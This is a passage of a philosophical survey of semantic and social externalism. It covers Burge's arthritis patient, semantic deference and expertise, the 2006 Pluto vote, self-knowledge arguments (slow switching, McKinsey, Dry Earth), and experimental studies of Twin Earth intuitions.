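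Woodfield accepted this for the diner and the student, who know that they are borrowing a word they don't understand, but he objected to extending it to everyone who understands a word imperfectly. Burge's patient, for example, isn't consciously quoting anyone. Learning is also gradual, while a mental symbol either has quotation marks or doesn't. A student who slowly comes to understand "synecdoche" would have to switch from one symbol to the other at some moment, and there seems to be no such moment.

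Recanati conceded both points. He considered saying that a word gets the quoted reading by default whenever the thinker has no concept of her own to connect it with. But he also held that nobody can think with a symbol that has no meaning yet, so the default would come too late. He finally proposed that a public word, once a person uses it in thinking, is itself a concept, and that other people's use determines its content from the start. Learning more about synecdoches then connects this concept to others. He admitted he didn't know how this happens, but he was sure it could be gradual.

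On this final version, a person need not intend anything about other speakers; she only has to pick up the word from them and think with it. That is much more plausible for ordinary speakers than an intention to mean what the doctor means. But Recanati made the example easier by choosing a woman with no ideas of her own about arthritis that could conflict with her doctor's use. Burge's patient has plenty of ideas about arthritis, and one of them is wrong. This version doesn't explain why, when his borrowed word merges with his own notion of aching limbs, the resulting concept still covers only joints, and Segal would deny that it does.

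### Learning from what other people say

Goldberg, in *Anti-Individualism*, argues from communication. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People often come to know things because someone tells them.
2. To gain knowledge in this way, a hearer must reliably understand what the speaker has said. A lucky guess isn't enough.
3. Speakers and hearers manage this even when they understand a word incompletely and in different ways, and without first comparing what they mean by it.
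4. They can do so because the norms of a public language, and not each person's private understanding, settle what the words mean.
5. So what a hearer comes to believe in this way depends partly on those norms.

Here the hearer need not have any view about experts, but she must be reliably disposed to take words in their standard sense. A patient who reads that a new drug helps with arthritis can tell his sister, and she can come to know it, even if he would have misapplied the word "arthritis" to a pain in his thigh.

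An internalist can question step 3. Perhaps the sister learns something only roughly like what her brother read, and perhaps that is enough for knowledge. This seems right for much casual talk, but not for cases like the leaflet about a third of the clinic's patients. An internalist can also question step 4, because a good listener tries to work out what the speaker means, which may not be what his words standardly mean. If the sister knows that her brother calls every ache "arthritis", she will discount what he says about his own health. But with strangers and leaflets she has little to go on except the standard meaning, and Goldberg's argument is strongest in those cases.

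### The patient who won't listen

Burge's patient immediately accepts the doctor's correction. If he instead told her she was wrong, whether he still had beliefs about arthritis would depend on the role deference plays in having a concept.

Greenberg lists several things that philosophers might mean by deferring to others. The weakest is belonging to a community and not stubbornly insisting on a deviant use of the word. Another is intending to use the word for whatever the experts use it for. The most demanding is tending to change one's use of the word when one notices that it differs from the experts' use. A stubborn patient has no such tendency, so if people had the concept because of that tendency, he would have lost the concept by arguing.

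That is the wrong result, at least if he thinks that doctors are mistaken about the disease, because he and the doctor are then contradicting each other. *Reference Without Deference*, by Cappelen and Deutsch, distinguishes epistemic deference, which is believing what experts tell us about a subject, from semantic deference, which is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to. This patient refuses only epistemic deference.

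Cappelen and Deutsch also describe people who refuse both. Alfred, an anarchist, has read Kripke and has trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. His neighbours have a baby called Alpha, and when he complains that Alpha screams at night, he is plainly talking about the baby. Cappelen and Deutsch conclude that sharing a meaning requires no deference of any kind, and that neither Putnam nor Burge ever thought it did. Their reading of Burge is partly right. He used the patient's reaction as evidence that we should take the patient's words in their usual sense, not as what gives them that sense. But Burge also thought that a speaker's attitude to communal conventions matters, and Alfred's case doesn't show otherwise, because Alfred hasn't adopted any other use for the name.

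A third patient might say, "I don't care what you call arthritis. I use the word for this ache, wherever it turns up." The word's meaning in English hasn't changed, but he has told us what he means by it, and what he says about his thigh may well be true. He is like Davidson's man who calls stools "chairs" and warns people that he does.

Deferring also doesn't guarantee a concept. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, imagines wanting to understand Frege better and intending his beliefs about Frege to have the same content as the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's, but this intention wouldn't give his beliefs that content. Requiring such an intention is also circular, because if the patient needs an intention about arthritis before he can think about arthritis, he must already be able to think about it.

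One could drop the intention and rely on connections between speakers. In an account that Speaks takes from Gilbert Harman, my word "oak" means oak because it is connected to the word as used by someone who can recognize oaks. Speaks asks why her word should give mine its meaning and not the reverse, since the connection runs both ways. The natural answer is that she uses the word as English speakers do, but this relies on the public language that Harman was trying to do without. *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2016) also replaces deference with causal and historical links, but between individual thoughts, and the same question arises about those links.

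For Burge's patient, then, deference is best understood as a sign that he shares a standard for the word with other people. He can still share that standard while arguing with his doctor, and he stops only if he adopts one of his own. Deference plays a larger role for the diner with the Czech menu. She has no history with the word, and her decision to go along with the menu determines whose use of "kachna" counts.

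This is close to what Greenberg calls the responsibility view, on which having a thought that involves a concept is at least partly a matter of being answerable to that concept's standards, whether or not one is disposed to meet them. The view covers the rheumatologist, the patient and Newton in the same way, unlike Peacocke's two sets of conditions. Its weakness is that Greenberg only sketches an account of what makes a person answerable to one standard and not another. An internalist may fairly say that the patient is answerable to his own standard until someone explains why he isn't.

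### Who the experts are

If other people's use sets the standard, we need to know which people. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that no choice of experts works. A leading rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin knows all about arthritis, but she has never used the English word, so she can hardly set its meaning. A linguist who knows the word's history may know no medicine. Even a brilliant English-speaking doctor could have a slightly wrong idea of the English word if her first language is Mandarin. If we require that the experts use the word correctly, we can't then explain correct use by pointing to the experts.

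The argument is effective against the idea that one privileged group gives the word its meaning. It is less effective if experts are just the people who are best at applying a standard that everyone shares, because nobody then has to identify them in advance. In the synecdoche example, the student's teacher might wrongly think that a synecdoche is any figure of speech. If his word meant whatever she meant by it, the answer to his question about Cicero would depend on her mistake. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, say that he believes what she tells him, but that the best experts in rhetoric fix what his word means. The teacher defers to those experts too, even if she knows their definition well.

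Recanati agrees with Davidson that chains of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring. Woodfield disagreed, citing cases in which people defer to others who defer in turn, with no clear stopping point. Thuns's *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (2020) also questions the requirement. The requirement is reasonable if it means only that somebody's dealings with elms must connect the word "elm" to elms, but it is too strong if it means that one person must have mastered the concept. Speaks reports a case of Greenberg's in which several experts have each mastered a different aspect of a concept and no one has mastered them all. This is probably normal for many diseases, since a radiologist and an immunologist each know things that the other takes on trust.

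Experts can disagree about a case while sharing a standard for applying a word. If two rheumatologists who share a standard for arthritis dispute whether a patient's knee is inflamed, the patient's belief that he has arthritis there is true or false whichever of them he trusts. In other cases, the standards differ. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, including oxygen. A jeweller who says that oxygen isn't a metal has made no mistake, because he learned the word and uses it among people who don't use it that way. If he took up astronomy, he would have to keep the two uses apart. When a patient's physiotherapist and doctor use "arthritis" differently, there may be no fact about which use determines the content of his belief.

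### The planet vote of 2006

Experts sometimes change a standard on purpose. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and for decades children learned that there were nine planets. Starting in 1992, astronomers found many other icy bodies in the same region, and in 2005 they announced one, later named Eris, that seemed larger than Pluto. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

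Suppose Ruth learned the nine planets at school and believed in 1990 that Pluto was one, though she could never have defined "planet". If astronomers discovered in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, she had been wrong all along, just as Archimedes would have been wrong to call a metal gold if it only resembled gold. If they instead changed what the word "planet" applies to, her belief was true in 1990.

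The history of the vote suggests that it changed the meaning of "planet". Earlier that month, a committee had proposed a definition that didn't require a planet to clear its neighbourhood. It would have kept Pluto and raised the number of planets to twelve. Adopting it would not have changed Pluto or anything that anyone had said or done in 1990, so it is hard to see how the use of the word in 1990 could already have excluded Pluto. There was some precedent for excluding it, since astronomers had stopped counting Ceres as a planet in the nineteenth century after finding many similar bodies near it. But they were free to ignore that precedent, so following it was a decision rather than a discovery about Pluto.

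Jackman's *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* defends our habit of using later conceptual developments to interpret what people thought earlier. People do say "We used to think that Pluto was a planet," which suggests that we were wrong. But this would make the truth of Ruth's belief depend on a vote that astronomers held sixteen years later. That is hard to accept when we can say instead that she was right by the standard of the time.

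Suppose Ruth slept through the vote. If her word meant whatever the experts currently meant by it, her concept would have changed overnight, a result McKinsey found absurd in his story about the rheumatologists. More plausibly, her concept changed gradually as she read newspapers and heard her children recite eight planets. Nobody can date the change exactly, but the same is true of most changes in a language.

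Some people heard about the vote and rejected it. Many planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they care about what a body is like, not what else is near its orbit. They agree with the union about Pluto's size and orbit, so the dispute is mostly about which classification is more useful. Ruth's uncle, who says Pluto will always be a planet to him, is probably just keeping the old use of the word. Astrologers count the Sun and the Moon as planets, and a vote by astronomers could not correct them.

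*An Interpretation and Defense of Social Externalism* (1998) defends the strong view that experts in the community, and not the environment, constitute reference. "Planet" is a good example for that view, since a vote changed what counts as one. But even here the vote didn't settle everything, because the definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, and nobody concluded that worlds around other stars weren't planets. The view is much less plausible for gold, because a vote to count some other metal as gold would change what the word means without changing the metal. Experts can decide how to classify things when the facts leave several good options.

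### What this does to theories of concepts

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of concepts. On the definition view, a concept is a set of conditions that a thing must meet to fall under it. On the prototype view, it is a summary of typical features, and a thing falls under it if it is similar enough to the summary. On the theory view, a concept gets its identity from a person's beliefs about what the things it covers are like and why.

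Any of these could describe how the patient sorts his ailments. He may compare the ache in his thigh with the familiar ache in his wrists, or he may have a theory that arthritis spreads. But if his prototype also determined what his concept covers, any ache similar enough to it would be arthritis, and he could not be wrong about his thigh. If his theory determined it, he and his doctor would have different concepts and could not disagree about arthritis. He and his doctor might even share a prototype, such as an elderly person with swollen fingers, although she would never apply the word to a thigh. If Burge is right, a person can sort things incorrectly by his own concept, so his way of sorting them can't determine what the concept covers.

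Prototype theorists can accept this. They can explain why people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one, without claiming that prototypes determine which animals are birds. Segal would resist separating these two tasks, because he thinks that what a person is disposed to infer is the best guide to which concept the person has.

Fodor defended a different view, informational atomism. Horsey (2006) explains in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* that, on this view, a concept's content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world. A thought is about elms because elms cause it in the right way, whatever the thinker believes about elms. Fodor's review of Peacocke in the London Review of Books, *Unpacking a dog*, distinguishes the question of how a person grasps a concept from the question of how the concept represents something. Fodor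 thought Peacocke was mistaken to answer the second by way of the first.

Atomism fits the arthritis case more easily than the other theories because it doesn't require the patient to have any particular belief about arthritis, so a false belief doesn't stop him from having the concept. Fodor described deference as "the use of experts as instruments". Putnam can use a botanist to detect elms, just as a chemist uses litmus paper to detect acids. In both cases a thought is correlated with the right things in the world, and it doesn't matter that Putnam's correlation depends on another person.

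Greenberg argues that the correlation is too weak. Suppose that I can't recognize jazz but would accept your corrections. You may be out of the room when I hear some, or too polite to correct me, so my thoughts about jazz won't reliably correlate with jazz. At best they correlate with your corrections, including your mistakes. Fodor allowed for error by holding that false uses of a concept depend on true ones, so that if the right things stopped causing the thought, the wrong things would stop too, but not the other way round. The patient doesn't fit this pattern, because he would go on thinking that he had arthritis in his thigh even if his doctor retired and nobody ever corrected him again.

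Atomism therefore explains how the patient can have the concept despite his mistake, but not why his concept applies only to conditions of the joints. Fodor didn't think social facts as such could help, since he held that what a person thinks depends only on how their head is connected to the world. *Intellect and Concept* argues that existing theories of concepts generally have a similar fault, because they neglect the norms that thinkers are accountable to. An atomist could add such norms, but content would then no longer consist only of lawful relations between mind and world.

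## Can people know what they think if others help to fix it?

Burge's patient doesn't know exactly what arthritis is, and he may never have wondered whose use of the word sets the standard for his own. Yet if someone asks what worries him, he can say at once that he thinks his arthritis has spread. Other people have to work out what he thinks from his behaviour, but he doesn't. In *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, Gibbons (1996) explains why many philosophers think externalism conflicts with this kind of self-knowledge. If things outside the patient help to determine what he thinks, it might seem that he has to investigate them before he can know what he thinks.

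People can know that something is true without knowing what makes it true. The arrangement of the molecules at a coin's edge makes the coin round, but anyone can see that it is round without knowing about molecules. Similarly, people may know what they think without knowing how others help to fix it. Philosophers who believe that externalism conflicts with self-knowledge have two better arguments. The first is that externalism implies that people know too little about their own minds. The second is that it implies that they could know too much about the world without looking at it.

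### Moving to Twin Earth without noticing

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. When he wakes up and asks for water, he is still thinking about H2O. But he now drinks XYZ and talks about it with people who have never come across anything else. Most externalists agree that his word "water" will eventually apply to XYZ and he will be thinking about twater. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar doesn't notice the change, and would say he has been thinking about the same liquid all his life.

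Burge discussed such a case in 1988, and Paul Boghossian turned it into an objection in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). Boghossian accepted that a person can know she is holding a dime without ruling out every imaginable forgery. But if counterfeit money is common around her, she has to rule out that the dime is counterfeit, even if she has never heard of the counterfeits. If the agents keep moving Oscar between the planets, thoughts about twater are like the counterfeit money. To know that he is thinking about water, he would have to rule out that he is thinking about twater, and he can't do that by reflection.

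If externalism is true, looking inward more carefully wouldn't help people know what they think. Boghossian compared the content of a thought to the value of a coin in a currency where all coins look the same and a coin's value depends on which mint made it. Nobody could tell what such a coin was worth by examining it.

Boghossian also ran the argument for "I have arthritis". In that version the two places differ in how people use the word, so a person could move between them without leaving Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) reports an example from Peter Ludlow. American and British speakers use "chicory" and "endive" in opposite ways, and many people can't tell the two salad greens apart. If an American moves to London and spends years among British cooks and grocers, her word "endive" will presumably come to apply to what she used to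 call "chicory". Ruth, who slept through the vote on Pluto, may have gone through a slow switch without leaving home.

One reply is that switches are rare, so most of us don't have to rule them out. This is convincing for water but less so for words like "endive", and Ludlow thinks that undetected switches between groups of speakers are common. He points out that different circles of philosophers use "pragmatism" for different doctrines. Ted Warfield answered that even frequent switches would show only that externalists in our world often lack self-knowledge, not that externalism rules it out. But as Jackman notes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, it would be significant enough if people did not necessarily know the contents of their own thoughts. Descartes thought that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else.

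Internalists may face the same problem. Many think a thought's content depends on its causal role, meaning what tends to produce it and what it leads to. Boghossian argued that nobody can observe a causal role by looking inward either, so it would be just as hard to explain how Oscar knows that he is thinking about water and not gin. He never doubted that people know such things, and he presented the argument as a paradox. According to a review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still thinks we lack a satisfactory account of how people know their own minds if externalism is true.

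### Thoughts that make themselves true

Burge replied that Oscar can know what he is thinking without comparing his thought with any other. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking that water is wet." He can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgement. The judgement takes its content from the thought it contains, so the two always match. If Oscar had the concept of twater instead, he would correctly judge that he was thinking about twater.

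Boghossian compared such judgements to "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone thinks it. A lost hiker can think it and be right, but we wouldn't say she knows where she is. One might suspect that Oscar's knowledge of his own thoughts is equally uninformative.

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens answered by distinguishing Oscar's knowledge of what he is thinking from his knowledge of whether it is the same as something else he might have thought. Burge's reply shows only that Oscar can have the first kind of knowledge. Whether that is enough depends on what knowledge requires. In *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Sorgiovanni (2015) formulates the principle that a person can know by reflection that she is thinking one thing only if she can distinguish it by reflection from any relevant alternative. On this principle, Burge's reply is not enough. Another common account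 requires instead that she wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. Oscar meets this requirement because, if he were thinking about twater, he would use the concept of twater in both the thought and his belief about it, so he wouldn't believe that he was thinking about water. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* notes that it is unclear which principle the objection relies on.

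The second account seems fairer to Oscar. He can use his thought to reason and to decide what to drink, while the hiker's thought "I am here now" won't help her find her way home.

But Burge's reply covers very little of what people know about themselves. Oscar can wrongly judge that he believes, fears or wants something, because making the judgement doesn't give him the belief, fear or desire. The reply doesn't even cover "I just now thought that water is wet", because the earlier thought is not part of the later judgement. It also doesn't cover the patient's worry about his thigh, which is a standing belief that he has even when he isn't thinking about it.

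An externalist can extend the reply to standing beliefs. When the patient judges that he believes he has arthritis, his judgement uses the same concept as the belief, since the same community helps to fix the content of both. He might be wrong about whether he believes it, but he won't attribute the wrong concept to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a further argument of Burge's. Critical reasoning means evaluating one's own reasons, and a person couldn't do this without knowing what her thoughts are. Burge concluded that anyone capable of critical reasoning is entitled to trust her judgements about her thoughts. Neither argument helps much with thoughts a person had before a switch.

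### What Oscar thought yesterday

Burge admitted that if Oscar later learns about the switches and asks whether he was thinking about water or twater yesterday, he may not know the answer. Boghossian used this admission to argue that Oscar never knew. In Ludlow's formulation, the argument runs:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew yesterday he still knows today.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
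3. He doesn't know today what he was thinking yesterday.
4. So he didn't know it yesterday either.

Externalists have denied each of the three premises. Anthony Brueckner denied the first, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A man who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he drives into a county full of fake barns, since he can no longer rule out that the barn is a fake. Brueckner thought a slow switch could make Oscar lose his knowledge in a similar way.

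Ludlow also denied the first premise, but because he thought the content of memories changes with the surroundings. After a switch to Twin Earth, Oscar recalls a thought about twater. Ludlow didn't think this made memory defective. If Oscar once learned that people can drown in water, it is useful for him to "remember" now that they can drown in twater. Brueckner answered that if Oscar can no longer recall anything about water, he has forgotten something, so the second premise is false.

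Burge denied the third premise. He held that memory preserves the content of earlier thoughts, so Oscar can still remember what he thought yesterday. Oscar can't tell whether that thought differs from the one he would express today in the same words, but this is again a question of comparing thoughts. Boghossian's version of the story rules out such memories because he stipulated, for simplicity, that each switch replaces Oscar's old concepts. He said it would be more interesting to let Oscar have both the old concepts and the new ones.

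The barn example seems enough to refute the first premise, whichever view of memory is right. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson complains that both sides have overlooked scientific findings about memory. The complaint is fair against Ludlow and Burge, who disagree about what memory does.

### An inference that only looks valid

If Oscar does keep both concepts, he can make mistakes in reasoning that he can't detect by thinking. Suppose the American in London developed a rash in Boston whenever she ate what people there call "endive". She reasons:

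- Endive gives me a rash.
- This soup contains endive.
- So this soup will give me a rash.

If Burge is right about memory, the first premise is about the American "endive" and the second is about the British one. The argument then equivocates, using a word in two senses as if it had only one. The soup is harmless, but the salad labelled "chicory" will give her a rash. People often equivocate and can usually discover it by asking themselves what they mean, but she would need to ask a grocer.

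On Ludlow's view of memory, all her thoughts about "endive" are now about the British one, so she commits no fallacy. Her argument is valid, but its first premise is false. The view therefore makes her memory false, even though what she believed about endive when she lived in Boston was true.

Boghossian raised this kind of objection to externalism in 1992. Sorgiovanni argues the problem is especially serious for Burge, who thinks a person's reasons are logical relations between her thoughts. If a move to London can prevent her from knowing whether one thought supports another, she doesn't know her own reasons in the way critical reasoning seems to require. Burge's self-verifying judgements don't help, because each concerns only one thought. She can know she is thinking each premise without knowing that the premises are about different leaves.

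Externalists probably have to accept this, though they can point out that something similar happens with names. A man who hears two friends talk about a "Dr Lee" may mistake two people for one and draw conclusions that don't follow, and he has to ask his friends to find out. But an internalist can say that the man's way of thinking of Dr Lee was the same throughout, so he was wrong about a fact and not about his own mind. The externalist has to admit that someone can make both kinds of mistake at once.

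### Discovering water from an armchair

The second argument is McKinsey's. In *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, McKinsey (1991) argued that these four claims can't all be true, where knowing something "from the armchair" means knowing it without investigating the outside world:

1. Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. He can know from the armchair that if he is thinking that water is wet, then water exists.
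3. If he can know both of these things from the armchair, he can deduce that water exists and so know that from the armchair too.
4. Nobody can know from the armchair that water exists.

McKinsey himself wrote "E" for whatever outside fact the externalist thinks Oscar's thought requires. The existence of water is the simplest example.

Burge's defence was that a thought can depend on something even if the thinker can't discover this by reflection. McKinsey agreed that this can happen. For example, Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can know that he exists without knowing anything about her. But McKinsey argued that if a state counted as wide merely because it couldn't exist without some outside thing, all of Oscar's thoughts would be wide, since he would have no thoughts if his mother had never lived, and externalism would be trivial. He concluded that externalists must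 think the concept of a water thought implies something about the outside world. Oscar could then infer this just by reasoning.

Brueckner replied that there is a third possibility, that thoughts about water depend on water in particular, which isn't trivial, but that we can discover this only by investigation. Another reason he gave for denying the second claim is that the Twin Earth story shows at most that dealing with water is one way to acquire the concept, not the only way. Burge himself allowed that a chemist in a world without water might acquire the concept by theorizing about H2O.

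Jessica Brown and Boghossian responded by weakening the conclusion. Oscar can know by reflection alone that he has no theory about the chemistry of water. If someone like him can get the concept only from water or from other speakers, he could deduce that either water or other speakers exist. Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, found this just as absurd. The weaker conclusion also makes the argument relevant to Burge's patient, who depends on other speakers.

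The other replies accept the second claim and deny one of the rest:

- **The first claim.** Bill Brewer held that to have the concept of water, a person must be able to pick out samples by perception. Oscar's knowledge of his own thought would then already rest on knowledge of water. Pierre Jacob thought it odd to reject externalism for the sake of introspection, when philosophers have come to doubt most of its supposed authority.
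- **The third claim.** Martin Davies and Crispin Wright argued that a good reason to believe some premises isn't always a reason to believe what follows from them. If Oscar must already take the existence of water for granted to be entitled to his premises, he can't use them to find out that it exists.
- **The fourth claim.** Sarah Sawyer accepted that Oscar can have some justification from the armchair for believing in water. She denied that it is strong enough to answer a sceptic who doubts the outside world.

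A simpler argument tests the third claim. If I have toothache, then teeth exist; I have toothache; so teeth exist. I plainly can't learn that conclusion by introspection. Boghossian, to whom Stephen Schiffer suggested the example, answered that introspection reveals only a toothache-like pain, which a toothless person could also feel. But an externalist can answer McKinsey in the same way, by saying that introspection reveals only a water-like thought. That amounts to giving up the first claim and is close to the two-content view, on which Oscar and his twin share part of what they think.

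### Dry Earth

Boghossian thought he could defend the second claim against the objection that we know only by investigation that "water" stands for a real substance. He imagined Dry Earth, where people seem to see a clear liquid in their lakes and taps and call it "water", but there is nothing there. They are all victims of the same mirage. Boghossian asked what concept, if any, they express by the word, and considered three answers:

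1. They have a concept made up of others, such as "the clear, tasteless liquid in our rivers and taps". Boghossian found this the most natural answer, but he thought an externalist couldn't give it. On Earth the concept of water is supposed to be simple, not a compound of other concepts, and whether a concept has parts should depend only on what is in the thinker's head.
2. They have a simple concept. But no liquid is there to fix what it applies to, so there is no fact about what would make "Water is wet" true.
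3. They have no concept at all.

He concluded that an externalist must choose the third answer. In that case, anyone who has a concept of water can infer that water exists or once existed.

The third answer is hard to believe. Boghossian compared Dry Earth to the history of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released when things burned. There was never any phlogiston, but the chemists who argued about it were surely thinking something. An externalist can say that the chemists' theory gave them the concept, but that doesn't explain the case of people on Dry Earth who, like Oscar, have no views about chemistry.

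Externalists have challenged both steps that lead to the third answer. Ludlow accepted that the structure of a concept might depend on the environment, though he admitted this was uncomfortable. Others deny that two concepts with different structures must correspond to a difference inside the head. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Brains in Vats* argues instead that one would have to know that water is a "substantial" kind and not a "superficial" one to learn from Twin Earth that the concept of water is wide, and nobody can know that by reflection alone. This fits Putnam's view that surface features would have settled what counted as water if the samples had shared no hidden structure. The people of Dry Earth have no samples, but they share an idea of those features, and an externalist could let that idea determine what their word would apply to. It is therefore doubtful that externalism by itself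 commits anyone to the second claim.

### From arthritis to other people

Boghossian said he could give a parallel argument against Burge's social externalism, but he didn't set it out. Presumably, the argument would be that the patient knows by reflection alone that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He also knows, having read Burge, that someone who incompletely understands arthritis can have beliefs about it only if other people use a word for it. So he can deduce that there are, or have been, other people.

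The deduction has a gap because the patient would need to know that his understanding is incomplete, and he doesn't know this until his doctor tells him. As far as he can tell by reflection alone, he might be like McKinsey's Arthur, who worked out the concept himself in a community that had no word for it.

Brown tried to close the gap with the example of a man who knows he is undecided about whether "sofa" applies to broad, overstuffed armchairs. Brown argued that if his concept nevertheless has a definite answer, other people must have supplied it, so he can infer that they exist. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye objected that his concept might simply be vague, in which case there would be no answer for him to be ignorant of or for other people to supply. Brown later conceded that, given this possibility, the man can't tell by reflection alone whether he is undecided in the sense her argument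 requires.

The diner with the Czech menu knows that she has no idea what "kachna" means. She might reason that she is thinking about a particular food, that she couldn't do so without help, and that there must therefore be people who know what kachna is. But suppose the menu is a film prop and a set designer made up the names of the dishes. Then she isn't thinking of any particular food when she orders kachna, and she can't discover this just by thinking. Burge's self-verifying judgements don't guarantee that she has a thought about kachna, only that she won't mistake it for another if she does.

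## Do people classify and defer as the argument says?

Putnam thought a traveller who pointed at a lake of XYZ and called it water would be wrong. Burge thought the patient in his example believes he has arthritis in his thigh. They expected readers to agree, and most philosophers did. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have asked other people to judge stories like these.

There was some reason to expect those people to side with Putnam. In the 1980s, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children said it was now a skunk, but older ones insisted it was still a raccoon. Many psychologists came to accept psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe the members of a natural kind share a hidden nature, even if they have no idea what it is.

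Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, based a theory of reference on psychological essentialism. In this theory, people recognize water by its look, taste and so on, but believe that something hidden makes it water. Their word applies to whatever shares the hidden nature of most of the samples they recognize. The theory therefore agrees with Putnam that XYZ is not water, and that people who take it for water because of its look and taste are mistaken. A descriptivist could accept much of this, because the belief in a hidden nature is in the speaker's head. Cain, in *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, even argues that psychological essentialism undermines a common form of externalism. But Jylkkä's theory works only if ordinary speakers treat the hidden nature as decisive, and experiments can test whether they do.

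### Tea and robot cats

In 1994, Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that participants put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, although people count salt water as water and tea as something else. Malt concluded that composition can't be the only thing that matters to whether people count a liquid as water.

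Malt's estimates show that a liquid's share of H2O doesn't settle what people call it. They are weaker evidence against Putnam. He claimed that a liquid with no H2O in it isn't water, and the estimates don't bear on that. He never claimed that people call every liquid that is mostly water "water". People make tea with water, and someone who says there is water in the teapot is right, even though the usual word for the drink is "tea".

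Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton came closer to testing Putnam's claim in 1996, with stories about familiar kinds such as cats. In one, a cat called Tibby turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, report that 58% of the answers in one experiment and 76% in the other fitted Kripke and Putnam's theory. Many participants also contradicted themselves, for example by accepting both that Tibby was a cat and that she wasn't. The experimenters inferred that people switch between two interpretations of "cat". *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data*, a thesis on later findings of this kind, also proposes that such words are ambiguous.

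### Water in one sense

Tobia and colleagues gave people a chance to say so. To avoid slanting the stories, they borrowed the wording from an earlier researcher who didn't know their hypothesis. They recruited 600 people online, and each read one story. Some read about a liquid on Twin Earth that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure, and others read about counterparts of gold or tigers. They could answer that the liquid is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but, if you think about what being water really means, not truly water in another. These are the answers of those who passed two comprehension checks, 391 people across all the versions of the story:

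| | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the liquid water?** | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| **Is the metal gold?** | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| **Is the animal a tiger?** | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter of people gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid also didn't look or behave like water, 81% said simply that it wasn't water, so people weren't just drawn to the longest option.

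In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the long answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the thing looked like the familiar kind, the average was 4.73 for the claim that it belongs to the kind in a sense and 4.39 for the claim that it ultimately doesn't. Both are only a little above the midpoint of 4, which might mean that people see XYZ as a borderline case. They might also say that a man who is five feet eleven is tall in a sense and in a sense not, although "tall" has only one meaning here. Tobia and colleagues recognized this possibility and suggested testing it.

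They have better evidence that the setting matters. In a further experiment with 456 people, some read that a university department had to provide water for a science test, and others read that a town required approval for home pools of water. Participants were more inclined to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule than under the department's. The same thing happened with genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at elite American universities, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

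An externalist can reply that people who apply a rule think about its purpose. A town presumably regulates pools because children can drown in them, and children can drown in XYZ too, so someone could want the rule to cover XYZ without thinking that XYZ is water. But the participants rated the plain statement that the liquid is water, so the externalist has to assume that they answered a different question from the one they were asked. A simpler explanation is that people sometimes use "water" for anything that serves the same purposes as water, a use Putnam himself allowed.

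It is less clear that the word has two separate senses. When Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja offered people the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" in 2009, only 17% chose it. In three experiments published in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jylkkä found that people consider both appearance and underlying nature. Their judgements were graded by how similar a new sample was to the familiar ones. This looks more like weighing two considerations than switching between two meanings. Graded judgements are also awkward for Putnam, because on his account XYZ either is or isn't the same liquid as water.

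### Mary at the pond

Koch and Wiegmann's *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2021) provides the strongest support for Putnam's verdict. In their story, people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. Participants had to say whether her statement was literally true or false. In one version, the group then lives there for forty years, drinking the liquid every day and calling it "water". In the other, they all fall into a deep sleep for forty years. At the end of both versions, Mary points to the same pond and repeats her statement.

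Two hundred native English speakers took part in this experiment, and another two hundred in one about salt. The table shows how many thought that the statement was true:

| | On arrival | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| **"Water", in daily use** | 16% | 40% |
| **"Water", after forty years asleep** | 13% | 11% |
| **"Salt", in daily use** | 19% | 53% |
| **"Salt", after forty years asleep** | 12% | 16% |

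When the traveller had just arrived, more than 80% of Koch and Wiegmann's participants agreed with Putnam that she was wrong, even though nobody in the story could have corrected her. That share is much higher than in Tobia and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because Koch and Wiegmann didn't give participants the option of answering both ways. It may also matter that they asked about a particular speaker who had brought her word from Earth, which is closer to Putnam's own example.

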